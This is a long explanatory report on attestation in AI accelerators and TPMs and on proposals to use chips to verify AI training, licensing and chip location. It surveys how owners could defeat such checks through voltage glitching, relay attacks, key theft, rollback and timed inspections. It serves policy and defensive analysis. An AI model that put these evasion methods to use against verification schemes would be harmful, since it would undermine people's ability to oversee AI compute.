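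Accounts differ on what happens if a check fails. The Blackwell paper says the GPU withholds its session keys until the chain passes. Gu and colleagues write that the H100 and its driver agree on keys before the check, and that after a successful check the user can choose to switch the GPU to its ready state. In the second account, software on the host controls whether the GPU is used. That works for customers who want to protect their own data, because they have no reason to ignore a failed check. A regulator would need a different arrangement, because the owner it is checking controls the host.

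TPMs may still help to attest other parts of an AI server, such as the controller that manages it remotely. According to the programme for an October conference (CHIPS Alliance, 2026), speakers from Microsoft and KonaSense proposed measuring each package in the controller's firmware separately and extending a combined hash into a PCR.

### A different key for each firmware version

The H100's way of deriving its attestation key resembles a general design called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which the Trusted Computing Group standardised for devices too small or simple to contain a TPM. DICE needs little more than a secret in the chip and a short program that runs first:

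1. The first program, which nobody can change, reads the chip's secret and hashes the next layer of firmware.
2. It combines the secret and the hash with a one-way function to produce a new secret.
3. It blocks access to the original secret until the next restart, then starts the next layer and gives it the new one.
4. That layer does the same for the layer above it.

Each layer can derive a signing key from its secret. The layer below issues the key's certificate, which contains the measurement of the firmware that received the key.

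The toy hash used earlier to explain PCRs can illustrate this. It joins the digits of two numbers, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose a chip's secret is 37, and the measurements are 41 for the approved first layer, 63 for an altered version of that layer, and 27 for the second layer.

| Chip and firmware | Secret given to the first layer | Secret given to the second layer |
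|---|---|---|
| Chip 37, approved first layer | 3741 gives 55 | 5527 gives 95 |
| Chip 37, altered first layer | 3763 gives 77 | 7727 gives 64 |
| Chip 52, approved first layer | 5241 gives 3 | 0327 gives 36 |

The altered firmware receives 77 and cannot work out 55, because a real one-way function, unlike the toy rule, cannot be reversed. It can sign reports, but only with a key whose certificate contains the altered measurement. The second layer's secret also changes, even though that layer's code is the same. In the last row, another chip with the approved firmware gets different secrets, so a key stolen from one chip does not expose the others.

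Verifiers can refuse any key tied to a flawed firmware version, as they can with a TPM's firmware-limited keys. This protection works only if the first program measures the next layer correctly and the chip's secret doesn't leak.

If the owner of an H100 changes one of the measured parts, the GPU should likewise produce a new attestation key and a new certificate for it. AMD advertises DICE identity and attestation for its competing Instinct MI350 accelerators.

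### Caliptra, an open root of trust

A verifier of an NVIDIA report has to rely on a root of trust that few outsiders can inspect. Caliptra, a project founded by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an attempt to replace such secret designs with a public one. It publishes the circuit design and firmware of a small security block that any company can build into a chip. CHIPS Alliance, which hosts the code, says in its overview *Caliptra* (2025) that the block is meant for makers of data-centre processors, GPUs and storage drives. Using the block and joining design discussions are free, and major technical decisions need three-quarters of the founders' votes.

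Caliptra creates a DICE identity each time it starts. The chip's boot code sends it measurements, and Caliptra stores them and signs reports about them. In this arrangement, Caliptra relies on other code for correct measurements, as a TPM does, but the messages stay inside the chip instead of crossing a motherboard. From version 2.0, the project also offers a larger subsystem that can load and check the chip's other firmware.

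CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 of the circuit design in October 2025, and its 2026 conference programme describes version 2.2. The programme also describes how data-centre operators can install their own identity certificates over SPDM, alongside the maker's. An operator could then recognise its machines without relying only on the maker's certificate.

It is much harder to establish which accelerators contain Caliptra. SemiAnalysis, writing in *Caliptra* soon after the project's launch in 2022, expected Microsoft and Google to require it in every processor, network chip and storage controller they bought for their data centres. Neither the 2025 overview nor the 2026 programme names an accelerator on sale that uses it. Microsoft helped to found the project and designs its own accelerator, the Maia 200, but *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) does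 not mention Caliptra or any other root of trust. That article is about performance, so the omission proves little. AMD's use of DICE does not show that it uses Caliptra, because a chip can use DICE without Caliptra.

Public source code would let a suspicious government look for hidden functions in the design. The government would still have to verify that the factory built the published design, which a signature from the finished chip cannot prove.

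| | TPM in a PC or server | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Separate chip, or a program on a protected processor | Processors inside the GPU, with an extra security chip on some boards |
| Key storage | Endorsement key or its seed in the TPM's permanent state; attestation key created for the owner | Identity key in fuses; attestation key derived from a fused secret and firmware measurements |
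| What is measured | The host's firmware, boot loader and kernel, combined in PCRs | The GPU's firmware and configuration, in 64 separate records |
| Who measures | Boot code on the host's main processor | The GPU |
| Who verifies | Anyone with the TPM maker's root certificate and the expected values | NVIDIA's service, or a local verifier that gets its reference data from NVIDIA |

### Reports about training runs

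Cloud customers use GPU attestation to protect their own data. Researchers who study AI governance want to use it to check what a chip's owner does. The largest AI models need thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make, so governments could in principle enforce rules through the chips. A report that the firmware is genuine would not be enough, because the firmware would also have to do something useful for the regulator.

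*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the firmware keep a record of training. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip, copy the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the chip's memory to the owner's storage, and hash the copy. It would either keep the hash in memory that only it can write to, or sign the hash and send it to a server the inspector trusts. The owner keeps the copy, so the inspector does not see the model, but the owner cannot later substitute different weights without changing the hash.

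The owner would have to provide a record of the training run that produced the logged weights, including the data and settings. Through a protocol meant to keep these details private, the inspector would test whether that run could have produced those weights and whether it followed the rules. Shavit treats parts of this test as open research problems.

The attested firmware is supposed to guarantee that the chip recorded its weights at unpredictable times and that nobody altered the record. A genuine report on the day of an inspection isn't enough, because an owner could train a forbidden model with older firmware that lacks the logging function, then install the new version before the inspector arrives. Shavit therefore calls for protection against rollback, and for chips to attest early that they have installed the update. Chipmakers would also have to stop signing firmware without the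 logging function. NVIDIA had already used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs.

Shavit proposes physical inspections as well as remote reports, because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips for tampering and read their logs. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips about as fast as an H100 and uses 314 of them for a year on a forbidden run of roughly 10^25 calculations. If each chip logs its weights once every ten days on average, a chip used in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one record from any given 30 days. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 0.3% chance of exposing the run (314 ÷ 100,000 × 0.95), so inspectors would need 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of finding one such chip.

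Shavit estimates that catching a run of that size within a month of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year in a future where the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The guarantee would cover only chips the owner lets the inspector monitor. Firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from climate modelling and other heavy computing, so Shavit expects some chips to be exempt at first. Many older chips also lack the necessary security features.

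### Operating licences

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposes in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that every high-performance data-centre AI chip carry a security module. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware and software were valid and up to date. Where the rules required it, the chip would also need a current licence, issued for that chip alone by its maker or a regulator. A government could let the licence lapse if, for example, it found that smugglers had obtained the chip.

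The module is supposed to guarantee that an unlicensed or outdated chip does no work. Attestation would also support claims about how the owner used the chip, such as how much computation went into a training run. The owner of a vulnerable TPM can choose not to install a fix, a problem that TPM verifiers have not solved and that the forced updates are meant to solve.

CNAS thinks that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have many of the necessary features, but warns that makers do not usually design them to resist a well-funded attacker who has physical possession of the hardware. It estimates that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to build adequate protection. Firmware updates could introduce an early form of licence sooner. Chips that show visible signs of tampering could follow, and then chips that resist tampering.

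*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes changing the hardware so that thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip each check the authorisation independently. The same team had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware because it would be the quickest to deploy, but now worries that a skilled physical attack on one critical point could disable it.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

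*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving the trusted firmware out of the accelerator. In this design, called FlexHEG, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a separate guarantee processor, which can read it. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

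The attested firmware runs on the guarantee processor and would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it. It is supposed to guarantee that a statement about the chip's work is true without revealing the work. For example, many guarantee processors could combine their counts of computation and sign a statement that a model's training used less than a certain amount. The firmware could also enforce rules, such as requiring a safety test before a large training run can continue. Depending on the agreement, the owner alone or a group of states could change those rules.

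The guarantee processor would also have to install updates regularly, perhaps every three months, or it would block the chip. This would give the firmware the same power over the chip as CNAS's licence.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare this design with cheaper ones. A firmware update could make existing accelerators require occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator, who would renew it only after receiving evidence that the owner had followed the rules. This could work on chips that run only signed firmware and refuse versions numbered below a minimum kept in secure memory. The update would need the chipmaker's help, and outsiders would find it hard to check the firmware of a chip whose design is secret. Petrie and Aarne also note that a well-timed voltage drop can defeat the signature check on chips that aren't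 protected against it.

They prefer to put the guarantee processor directly in the accelerator's data path, possibly by modifying its network card, so that inspectors would not need to trust the accelerator's own firmware. Building the new parts into the accelerator itself would be more secure but slow. They estimate that adding the parts to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the forefront of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

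How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether the promise is about past or future use. To verify past use, the enclosure only has to show evidence of tampering, because an inspector can then discount that chip's reports. A promise about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules, since visible damage won't deter a state that openly abandons an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think the design has its most distinctive advantages in agreements between states.

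### Checking where a chip is

Location verification requires much less of the firmware than these schemes do. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. A report signed by a GPU identifies the chip but not the country it is in.

One way to check a chip's location is to have a server at a known place send it a challenge, which the chip signs and returns at once, and to time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

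A location check works only if the firmware guarantees that the answer came from the chip being checked. If the owner could copy the signing key, an ordinary computer at the approved address could answer while the chip operated somewhere else. The firmware doesn't need any information about the chip's workload. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that accurate location reports could also reduce the burden on honest owners by letting them show that their chips had not gone to a restricted buyer.

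The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some kind of check on exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to include it in the annual defence bill. On 18 November, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) described the bill as still under negotiation, with the final text expected in December.

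The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as is practicable with existing techniques. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The options in an earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), include timed signals to a trusted server that use "secure software or firmware", inspections at the buyer's site, and certificates in which an American company states that it still controls its chips. These certificates are a company's statements and involve no cryptography, though news reports sometimes call them attestations.

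Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, who said NVIDIA's staff had told him the company could implement the measures. The staff put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

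Even if the bill passes, exporters may not have to use attested firmware, because the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman wants any such inspections to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

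## Which TPM attacks carry over to AI accelerators

The schemes for logging training runs, licensing chips and checking their location all require a chip's reports to be accurate even when its owner wants to falsify them. A TPM's owner can falsify its reports in several ways, but each depends on a feature of the TPM or its host computer that an accelerator may lack.

| Attack on a TPM | Assumption it breaks | Access needed | Reported cost and time | Can the attacker forge a quote? | Is a patch enough? |
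|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the bus | A released secret stays private on its way to the processor | Open case, probes on the motherboard | From under $10; 43 seconds to a few hours | No, unless the attacker can also alter the traffic | Software could encrypt the traffic, but Windows does not |
| Resetting the TPM | The PCRs return to zero only when the computer restarts | Brief access to the motherboard, or administrator control on some firmware | $0 to $5; under ten minutes | Yes, from that one TPM | Only against resets by software |
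| Timing signatures | Private keys never leave the TPM | An account on the computer, or in one test a network connection | No special equipment; 3 minutes to 5 hours | Yes, on any computer | Yes for new keys, but not for keys already copied |
| Disturbing the voltage | The TPM's processor runs only approved code and keeps its secrets | Open case | About $195; two to three hours | Very probably, on any computer | No |
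| Restoring old state | Stored data is the latest version | Open case, access to the flash chip | A $5 microcontroller; 5 to 40 hours for a four-digit PIN | No | On some machines; others need different hardware |
| Getting a false key certified | A certified key is inside a TPM | Privileged commands, case closed | No special equipment; about 3 minutes to 2 hours for the timing flaw | Yes, on any computer | Yes, if the authority confirms the update and replaces old certificates |

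A verifier should care most about how many computers an attacker can fake after one success. The reset attack by Werling and colleagues produces false quotes from only one TPM, but an owner who copies a key, or gets a false key certified, can answer attestation requests for any number of computers. The voltage attack by Jacob and colleagues is the worst of the six by this measure, because it very probably yields such a key and no update removes the flaw.

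### Buses, resets and stored state

A discrete TPM receives its measurements over a bus, where the machine's owner can swap a bad hash for a good one. NVIDIA's H100 GPU measures its own firmware and signs the result inside the chip, so this attack does not carry over to it.

The remaining wires are still exposed to other attacks. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver sends to the GPU. The driver and GPU encrypt the contents of each command but leave most of its metadata readable and changeable, so an attacker on the host could repeat, reorder or drop commands. That could disrupt a customer's computation, but it does not reveal the signing key or change the firmware measurements. On boards with an extra security chip, the connection to that chip is also exposed. The GPU's read-only code repeats the chip's check, so an owner who disabled the chip should still be unable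 to run unsigned firmware.

Resetting a TPM works as an attack because altered software keeps running on the main processor and supplies the replacement measurements. An owner can also restart a GPU without restarting its host, even by unplugging it and plugging it back in. But the restart removes the GPU's running firmware along with the measurements, and the GPU then measures whatever it loads next.

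This protection depends on details that NVIDIA has not published. Outsiders cannot see exactly how the GPU's several small processors start one another, so they cannot rule out that an attacker could restart one alone. Caliptra, an open design, accepts measurements from other code on the chip, so a chipmaker using it would have to ensure that nobody could reset Caliptra while that code kept running.

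Attackers can also use a reset line to cause errors. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) describes how attackers made the processor in an Xbox 360 games console skip a signature check by pulsing its reset pin for 100 nanoseconds, too briefly for a full reset.

Restoring old state is less of a problem for the H100's reports, because the GPU's keys come from fuses and there is no encrypted key file for an owner to restore. The GPU's start-up firmware is stored outside the chip, so an owner could put back an old version, but the report should then include that version number, and a verifier can refuse it.

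The governance proposals would bring the problem back, because they depend on a training log, a count of computation or a licence that has to survive a power cut. An owner who could restore yesterday's copy could erase a day's use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that each chip keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued about its work, so that an inspector would notice if the owner withheld one. They also want any such counter to have a maximum that nobody can reach, a precaution that the flash chips in the PIN attack lacked.

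### Signing code, start-up code and certificates

It is not known whether the H100's signing time leaks information about its nonces. Gu and colleagues list published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that use electromagnetic emissions, shared caches, faulty isolation between users and injected code, but none of these attacks targets the keys that sign reports. The signing firmware is secret, so outsiders cannot check it for the timing flaw found in Intel's and STMicroelectronics' TPMs. An owner can still request reports and time them, as the TPM-Fail researchers did with TPMs.

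If the H100 had such a leak, a patch would replace the leaking key as well as the faulty code, because new firmware gives the GPU, unlike a TPM, a new attestation key. However, the GPU's identity key, its most valuable key, signs the attestation key's certificate, whereas a TPM's endorsement key was protected from TPM-Fail because it normally signs nothing. If the GPU makes a new signature at each start, an owner could collect signatures from the identity key by restarting the GPU thousands of times.

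The voltage attack is the most likely to carry over. Any chip that checks its own firmware needs a first program that nothing else checks, and researchers have already defeated that program in other NVIDIA chips. Bittner and colleagues attacked the Tegra X2, a chip used in Tesla's driver-assistance system and in Mercedes-Benz dashboards. Its read-only memory contained a hidden boot loader for factory testing, which NVIDIA disables with fuses before sale. A brief voltage drop re-enabled it, which let the researchers run their own code with the highest privileges and extract the start-up code and the keys that decrypt later stages.

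NVIDIA repeated the experiment and confirmed that it worked on the X2 and earlier Tegra chips, which firmware patches cannot easily protect. The company said that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures.

The Tegra attack may not carry over to data-centre GPUs, because the chips differ and NVIDIA may have applied what it learned. The list by Gu and colleagues includes no voltage attack on an H100, but that is weak reassurance. A GPU that costs about $30,000 probably attracts fewer destructive experiments than a laptop does, and an owner who succeeded would have no reason to publish.

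The two certification flaws of August 2026 have no direct counterpart on the H100, because the GPU certifies its own attestation key without involving the owner in a test like the one those flaws defeat. But this means the GPU's own code controls which keys are certified. An owner who controlled that code, perhaps after a voltage attack, might be able to use the identity key to certify a key of their choice.

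### What changes when the owner is the adversary

A company that wants to evade a rule may have 100,000 identical GPUs and several years to attack them, whereas a laptop thief has one machine and limited time. The company can ruin some of its GPUs while it learns. At $30,000 each, 100 ruined GPUs would cost $3 million, a thousandth of the fleet's value.

Most of the work in a voltage attack is preparation. Once researchers had found the right settings for AMD's server processors, they needed far fewer attempts for each success. An owner can find the settings on spare chips and then repeat the attack on the target chips.

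Bittner and colleagues describe a first step in which the attacker runs a small program that repeatedly adds numbers and prints the results, then disturbs the chip in different ways until a sum comes out wrong. This shows which supply line to disturb and how. The step is easy for a GPU's owner, who can run such a program at any time, but often hard for a thief, who may be unable to run any code on a locked device.

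The owner also controls the conditions the chip needs to calculate correctly. Bittner and colleagues list supply voltage, a stable clock, temperature and electromagnetic field strength. The company that runs a data centre provides the power and the cooling, and it can replace any part of the board around the chip.

An owner who controls the host can also time replies precisely, postpone updates, or disconnect a GPU and report a fault. Confidential computing does not guarantee that a GPU will stay reachable, so a verifier has to decide how to treat missing reports. Treating every one as a violation would wrongly accuse owners whose hardware has failed, but accepting excuses would give owners a simple way to avoid reporting.

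The makers of AI accelerators did not design them to withstand every physical attack by an owner, and the security model for confidential computing excludes the most sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern GPU package to probe it is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That risk will deter someone who needs the data in that particular GPU, but it will deter an owner with spare GPUs much less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes a RAND report on the H100's security features, which "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

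### An honest chip that answers for another

In a relay attack, an owner answers a challenge meant for one chip with a report from another, and may not need to attack either chip. Suppose a verifier wants to know which firmware the GPU in rack 12 is running and sends a challenge to that rack's computer. The computer forwards the challenge to an unmodified GPU in rack 40, which signs a true report about itself. The computer then returns that report as if it came from the GPU in rack 12. The challenge is fresh, the signature is genuine and the measurements match, but the report describes the wrong GPU.

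An attestation report's certificates identify the GPU that signed it, so a verifier can detect a report from the wrong GPU if it keeps a register of chips, but not if it accepts reports from any genuine GPU. The owner can still evade a register by listing a genuine GPU from the start as the one in rack 12, leaving it idle and doing the forbidden work on an unregistered chip.

Timing the reply can show that the answering chip is in the right region, but not that it is in the right rack. A detour to a rack 30 metres away adds about a fifth of a microsecond at the speed of light, far less than the ordinary variation in a network reply.

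SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarises research that tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from getting a client to check a genuine server and then send its encrypted data to a malicious one. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

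Physical attacks on the host's processor make relaying easier. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built an interposer for under $1,000 that records traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so repeated data produces recognisable patterns, and the researchers recovered an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server by observing a single signature. They also used this access to pass off another computer's NVIDIA report as their own, but they did not extract a key from the GPU. Intel (2025) replied that it does not claim its products resist such attacks. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix for its affected processors.

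The same interposer would not fit an H100's own memory, because that memory is in the same package as the GPU. But NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the host to connect the right GPU to the right virtual machine, so an owner who can forge the host's report can undermine that pairing without opening the GPU.

Baker and colleagues propose that the chips in a cluster check one another. Before a GPU exchanged data with a neighbour, the neighbour would have to present a certificate signed by the verifier. Encryption or repeated challenges would then confirm that the same chips stayed connected. An unregistered chip could still work alone but could not join a large training run with registered ones. An owner with enough unregistered chips could build a separate cluster, so the verifier also needs a way to find hidden data centres.

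### True reports about flawed firmware

An owner can also exploit a bug in the approved firmware without attacking the chip, its keys or the verifier. As with a TPM, the measurements don't change if the owner takes control after start-up, so the next report still correctly shows that the approved firmware was loaded.

The Tegra family shows how a physical attack can expose a flaw of this kind. Bittner and colleagues recount that several researchers used voltage drops on the Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch, to read start-up code that NVIDIA had kept secret. In that code they found a programming error that let them run unauthorised software. NVIDIA and Nintendo could not fix the error in chips they had already sold, because the start-up code is read-only.

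An owner may need to open or disturb only one chip to find a software flaw that works on all the others. This weakens the common argument that physical attacks do not scale. Ansari applies that argument to states, which could edit the circuits of individual chips in a laboratory but could hardly do so thousands of times.

Such flaws are common in comparable products. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. They recommend that the trusted software be small and do little. Small programs are easier to audit or even to prove correct, and some of the programs that isolate virtual machines have tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in Linux. A verifier can also stop accepting a version once someone reports a flaw in it, but not while only the owner knows about the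 flaw.

### How designers and verifiers can respond

Putting the root of trust inside the accelerator removes the cheapest attacks in the table. Nobody has published an attack on the H100 comparable to the TPM reset, and the chip's design suggests that the same method would fail.

Signing code that takes the same time for every nonce would prevent a repeat of TPM-Fail, and designers know how to write it. Such code can still leak signing keys to someone with access to the hardware, as Chuang and colleagues showed by recovering keys from an AMD server's memory traffic. An accelerator could avoid that leak by signing entirely within the chip.

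Glitch detectors and repeated checks make voltage attacks harder but take up space on the chip. One proposal for AI chips would spread thousands of security blocks across each chip, each block with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari thinks this may barely be enough once designers add detectors and side-channel protection, judging by what smartcards and payment terminals have needed. A single protected processor has room for better defences, but an attacker can concentrate on it.

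*Frequent challenges* make it risky to switch firmware between reports. If challenges arrive at random moments and average one an hour, an owner who runs unapproved firmware for three hours has about a 5% chance of receiving none. The deadline for replying must be too short for the owner to restart the chip with approved firmware first. Baker and colleagues warn that such challenges may be impossible in a data centre that must stay disconnected from outside networks. Challenges would also fail against an owner who had copied the key, because the owner's software could use it to answer every one.

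For a data centre without that connection, Baker and colleagues suggest an on-chip counter that rises with every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. An inspector could read it months later. Electricity meters could provide separate evidence of whether the chips had been working when the owner said they were idle.

If a key leaks, NVIDIA can revoke it without affecting other GPUs, but only after someone discovers the leak. A verifier might notice the leak if one identity sent two replies at the same time, but a careful owner would never let that happen.

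Per-chip keys also limit what an owner can do with a stolen key, if the verifier requires an attestation from every registered chip. An owner who extracts one key can then impersonate only that chip, and must repeat the extraction for each additional one. If the verifier accepts attestations from any genuine chip, the owner could use one stolen key to attest for the entire data centre.

Enclosures are meant to prevent the physical access that most of these attacks need. Petrie and colleagues propose a tamper-proof enclosure and note that several AI chips could share it. The enclosure has to cover more than the chip, since the attack on AMD's processors also needed access to the voltage regulator and the flash chip on the motherboard.

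### How many chips to inspect

Enclosures are useful only if someone looks at them, and inspectors cannot look at every chip. Suppose that an owner has altered 1% of a large fleet, that inspectors choose chips at random, and that an inspection always reveals an alteration. One inspection has a 99% chance of missing, and two have a chance of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. After n inspections, the chance of having found at least one altered chip is:

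`P = 1 - 0.99^n`

With n = 299, 0.99^n falls just below 0.05, so about 300 inspections give a 95% chance. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The share of altered chips matters a great deal:

| Share of chips altered | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

It is therefore fairly easy to catch an owner who needs thousands of altered chips for a large training run, but not one who needs only a few. This is another reason to require an attestation response from every registered chip. If one stolen key could produce valid attestations for a fleet of 100,000 chips, the owner would have to attack only one chip, and 300 inspections would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

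It is optimistic to assume that inspection always reveals an alteration. If it reveals only half of them, inspectors need 598 inspections instead of 299. Extracting a key can leave a bare chip looking and behaving as it did before, so inspectors would depend on marks on the enclosure. Random sampling also covers only chips on the inspector's list, and an owner who knows the inspection date in advance can repair or hide the altered ones.

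Some chips might be altered at the factory. Ansari considers a hidden design change, which would affect an entire production run, a more serious threat from states than attacks on single chips. Comparing an enclosure with its photograph would not reveal such a change. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping a few sampled chips layer by layer and using an electron microscope to scan at least the part that holds the security functions. They would include the memory that holds the first program the chip runs, because malicious firmware that reports on itself can leave out its own changes.

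### What advocates and sceptics conclude

Advocates of hardware-based verification mostly accept that a determined owner can break a chip. Ansari argues that the protection can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating cost a company more than compliance and lets inspectors detect cheating by a state, as nuclear safeguards try to do. He thinks commercial remote attestation is achievable in the near term but says a version good enough for governance still needs research and development.

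That standard seems reasonable when cheating requires altering many chips and each alteration leaves evidence. Attacks that use software flaws or copied keys may not meet either condition, so the standard supports using enclosures and inspections more than it supports relying on signed reports alone.

Estimates of how long better hardware would take are short and rest on little evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to five years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls resistance to state attackers an active area of research and mentions a range of 18 months to four years. CNAS gave the same range in 2024, so this may be one estimate repeated. *AI Security Priorities* adds that the current American standard for secure hardware was not explicitly designed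 to resist state attackers.

Location checks have the most immediate support. The chip industry complains that the technology is untested. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, replies that there are working prototypes on H100s, and objects that companies want proof at global scale before they will allow deployment. The prototypes show that a GPU can respond to a location challenge, but not that its key would be safe from an owner who tried to steal it.

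*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, would be affordable, produce leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also finds that such systems have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Evidence used only to decide where to inspect can be useful even if some owners can fake it.

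Baker and colleagues are the most sceptical about relying on the chip itself, although they think states could eventually verify an agreement on AI. They say that verification built into AI chips faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges", and they cite TPM-Fail as a case of one person with a laptop defeating a certified product. The STMicroelectronics chip in that study was certified, but accounts conflict on whether Intel's TPM was. Experts interviewed by Baker's team said that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. The team also sees a conflict of incentives, because better security can slow an AI chip or delay its release.

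Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing AI chips may turn out to be secure enough, and that Apple's phones, which were easy to break into a decade ago, are now much harder. But if the chips are not secure enough, a flaw in the hardware can be permanent. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

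Baker and colleagues would therefore add verification hardware outside the AI chip. Devices on the network cables would record samples of the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure power use, so that inspectors could compare both with what the owner declared. The owner and the verifier would both examine the devices' design, and the verifier could buy the parts from suppliers it trusts. A simple, single-purpose device is easier to protect than a GPU and far cheaper to replace if it is faulty. These devices would still sit in the owner's building and need their own keys, enclosures and inspections. Baker and colleagues expect that owners could get around them too until there is much more research and testing.
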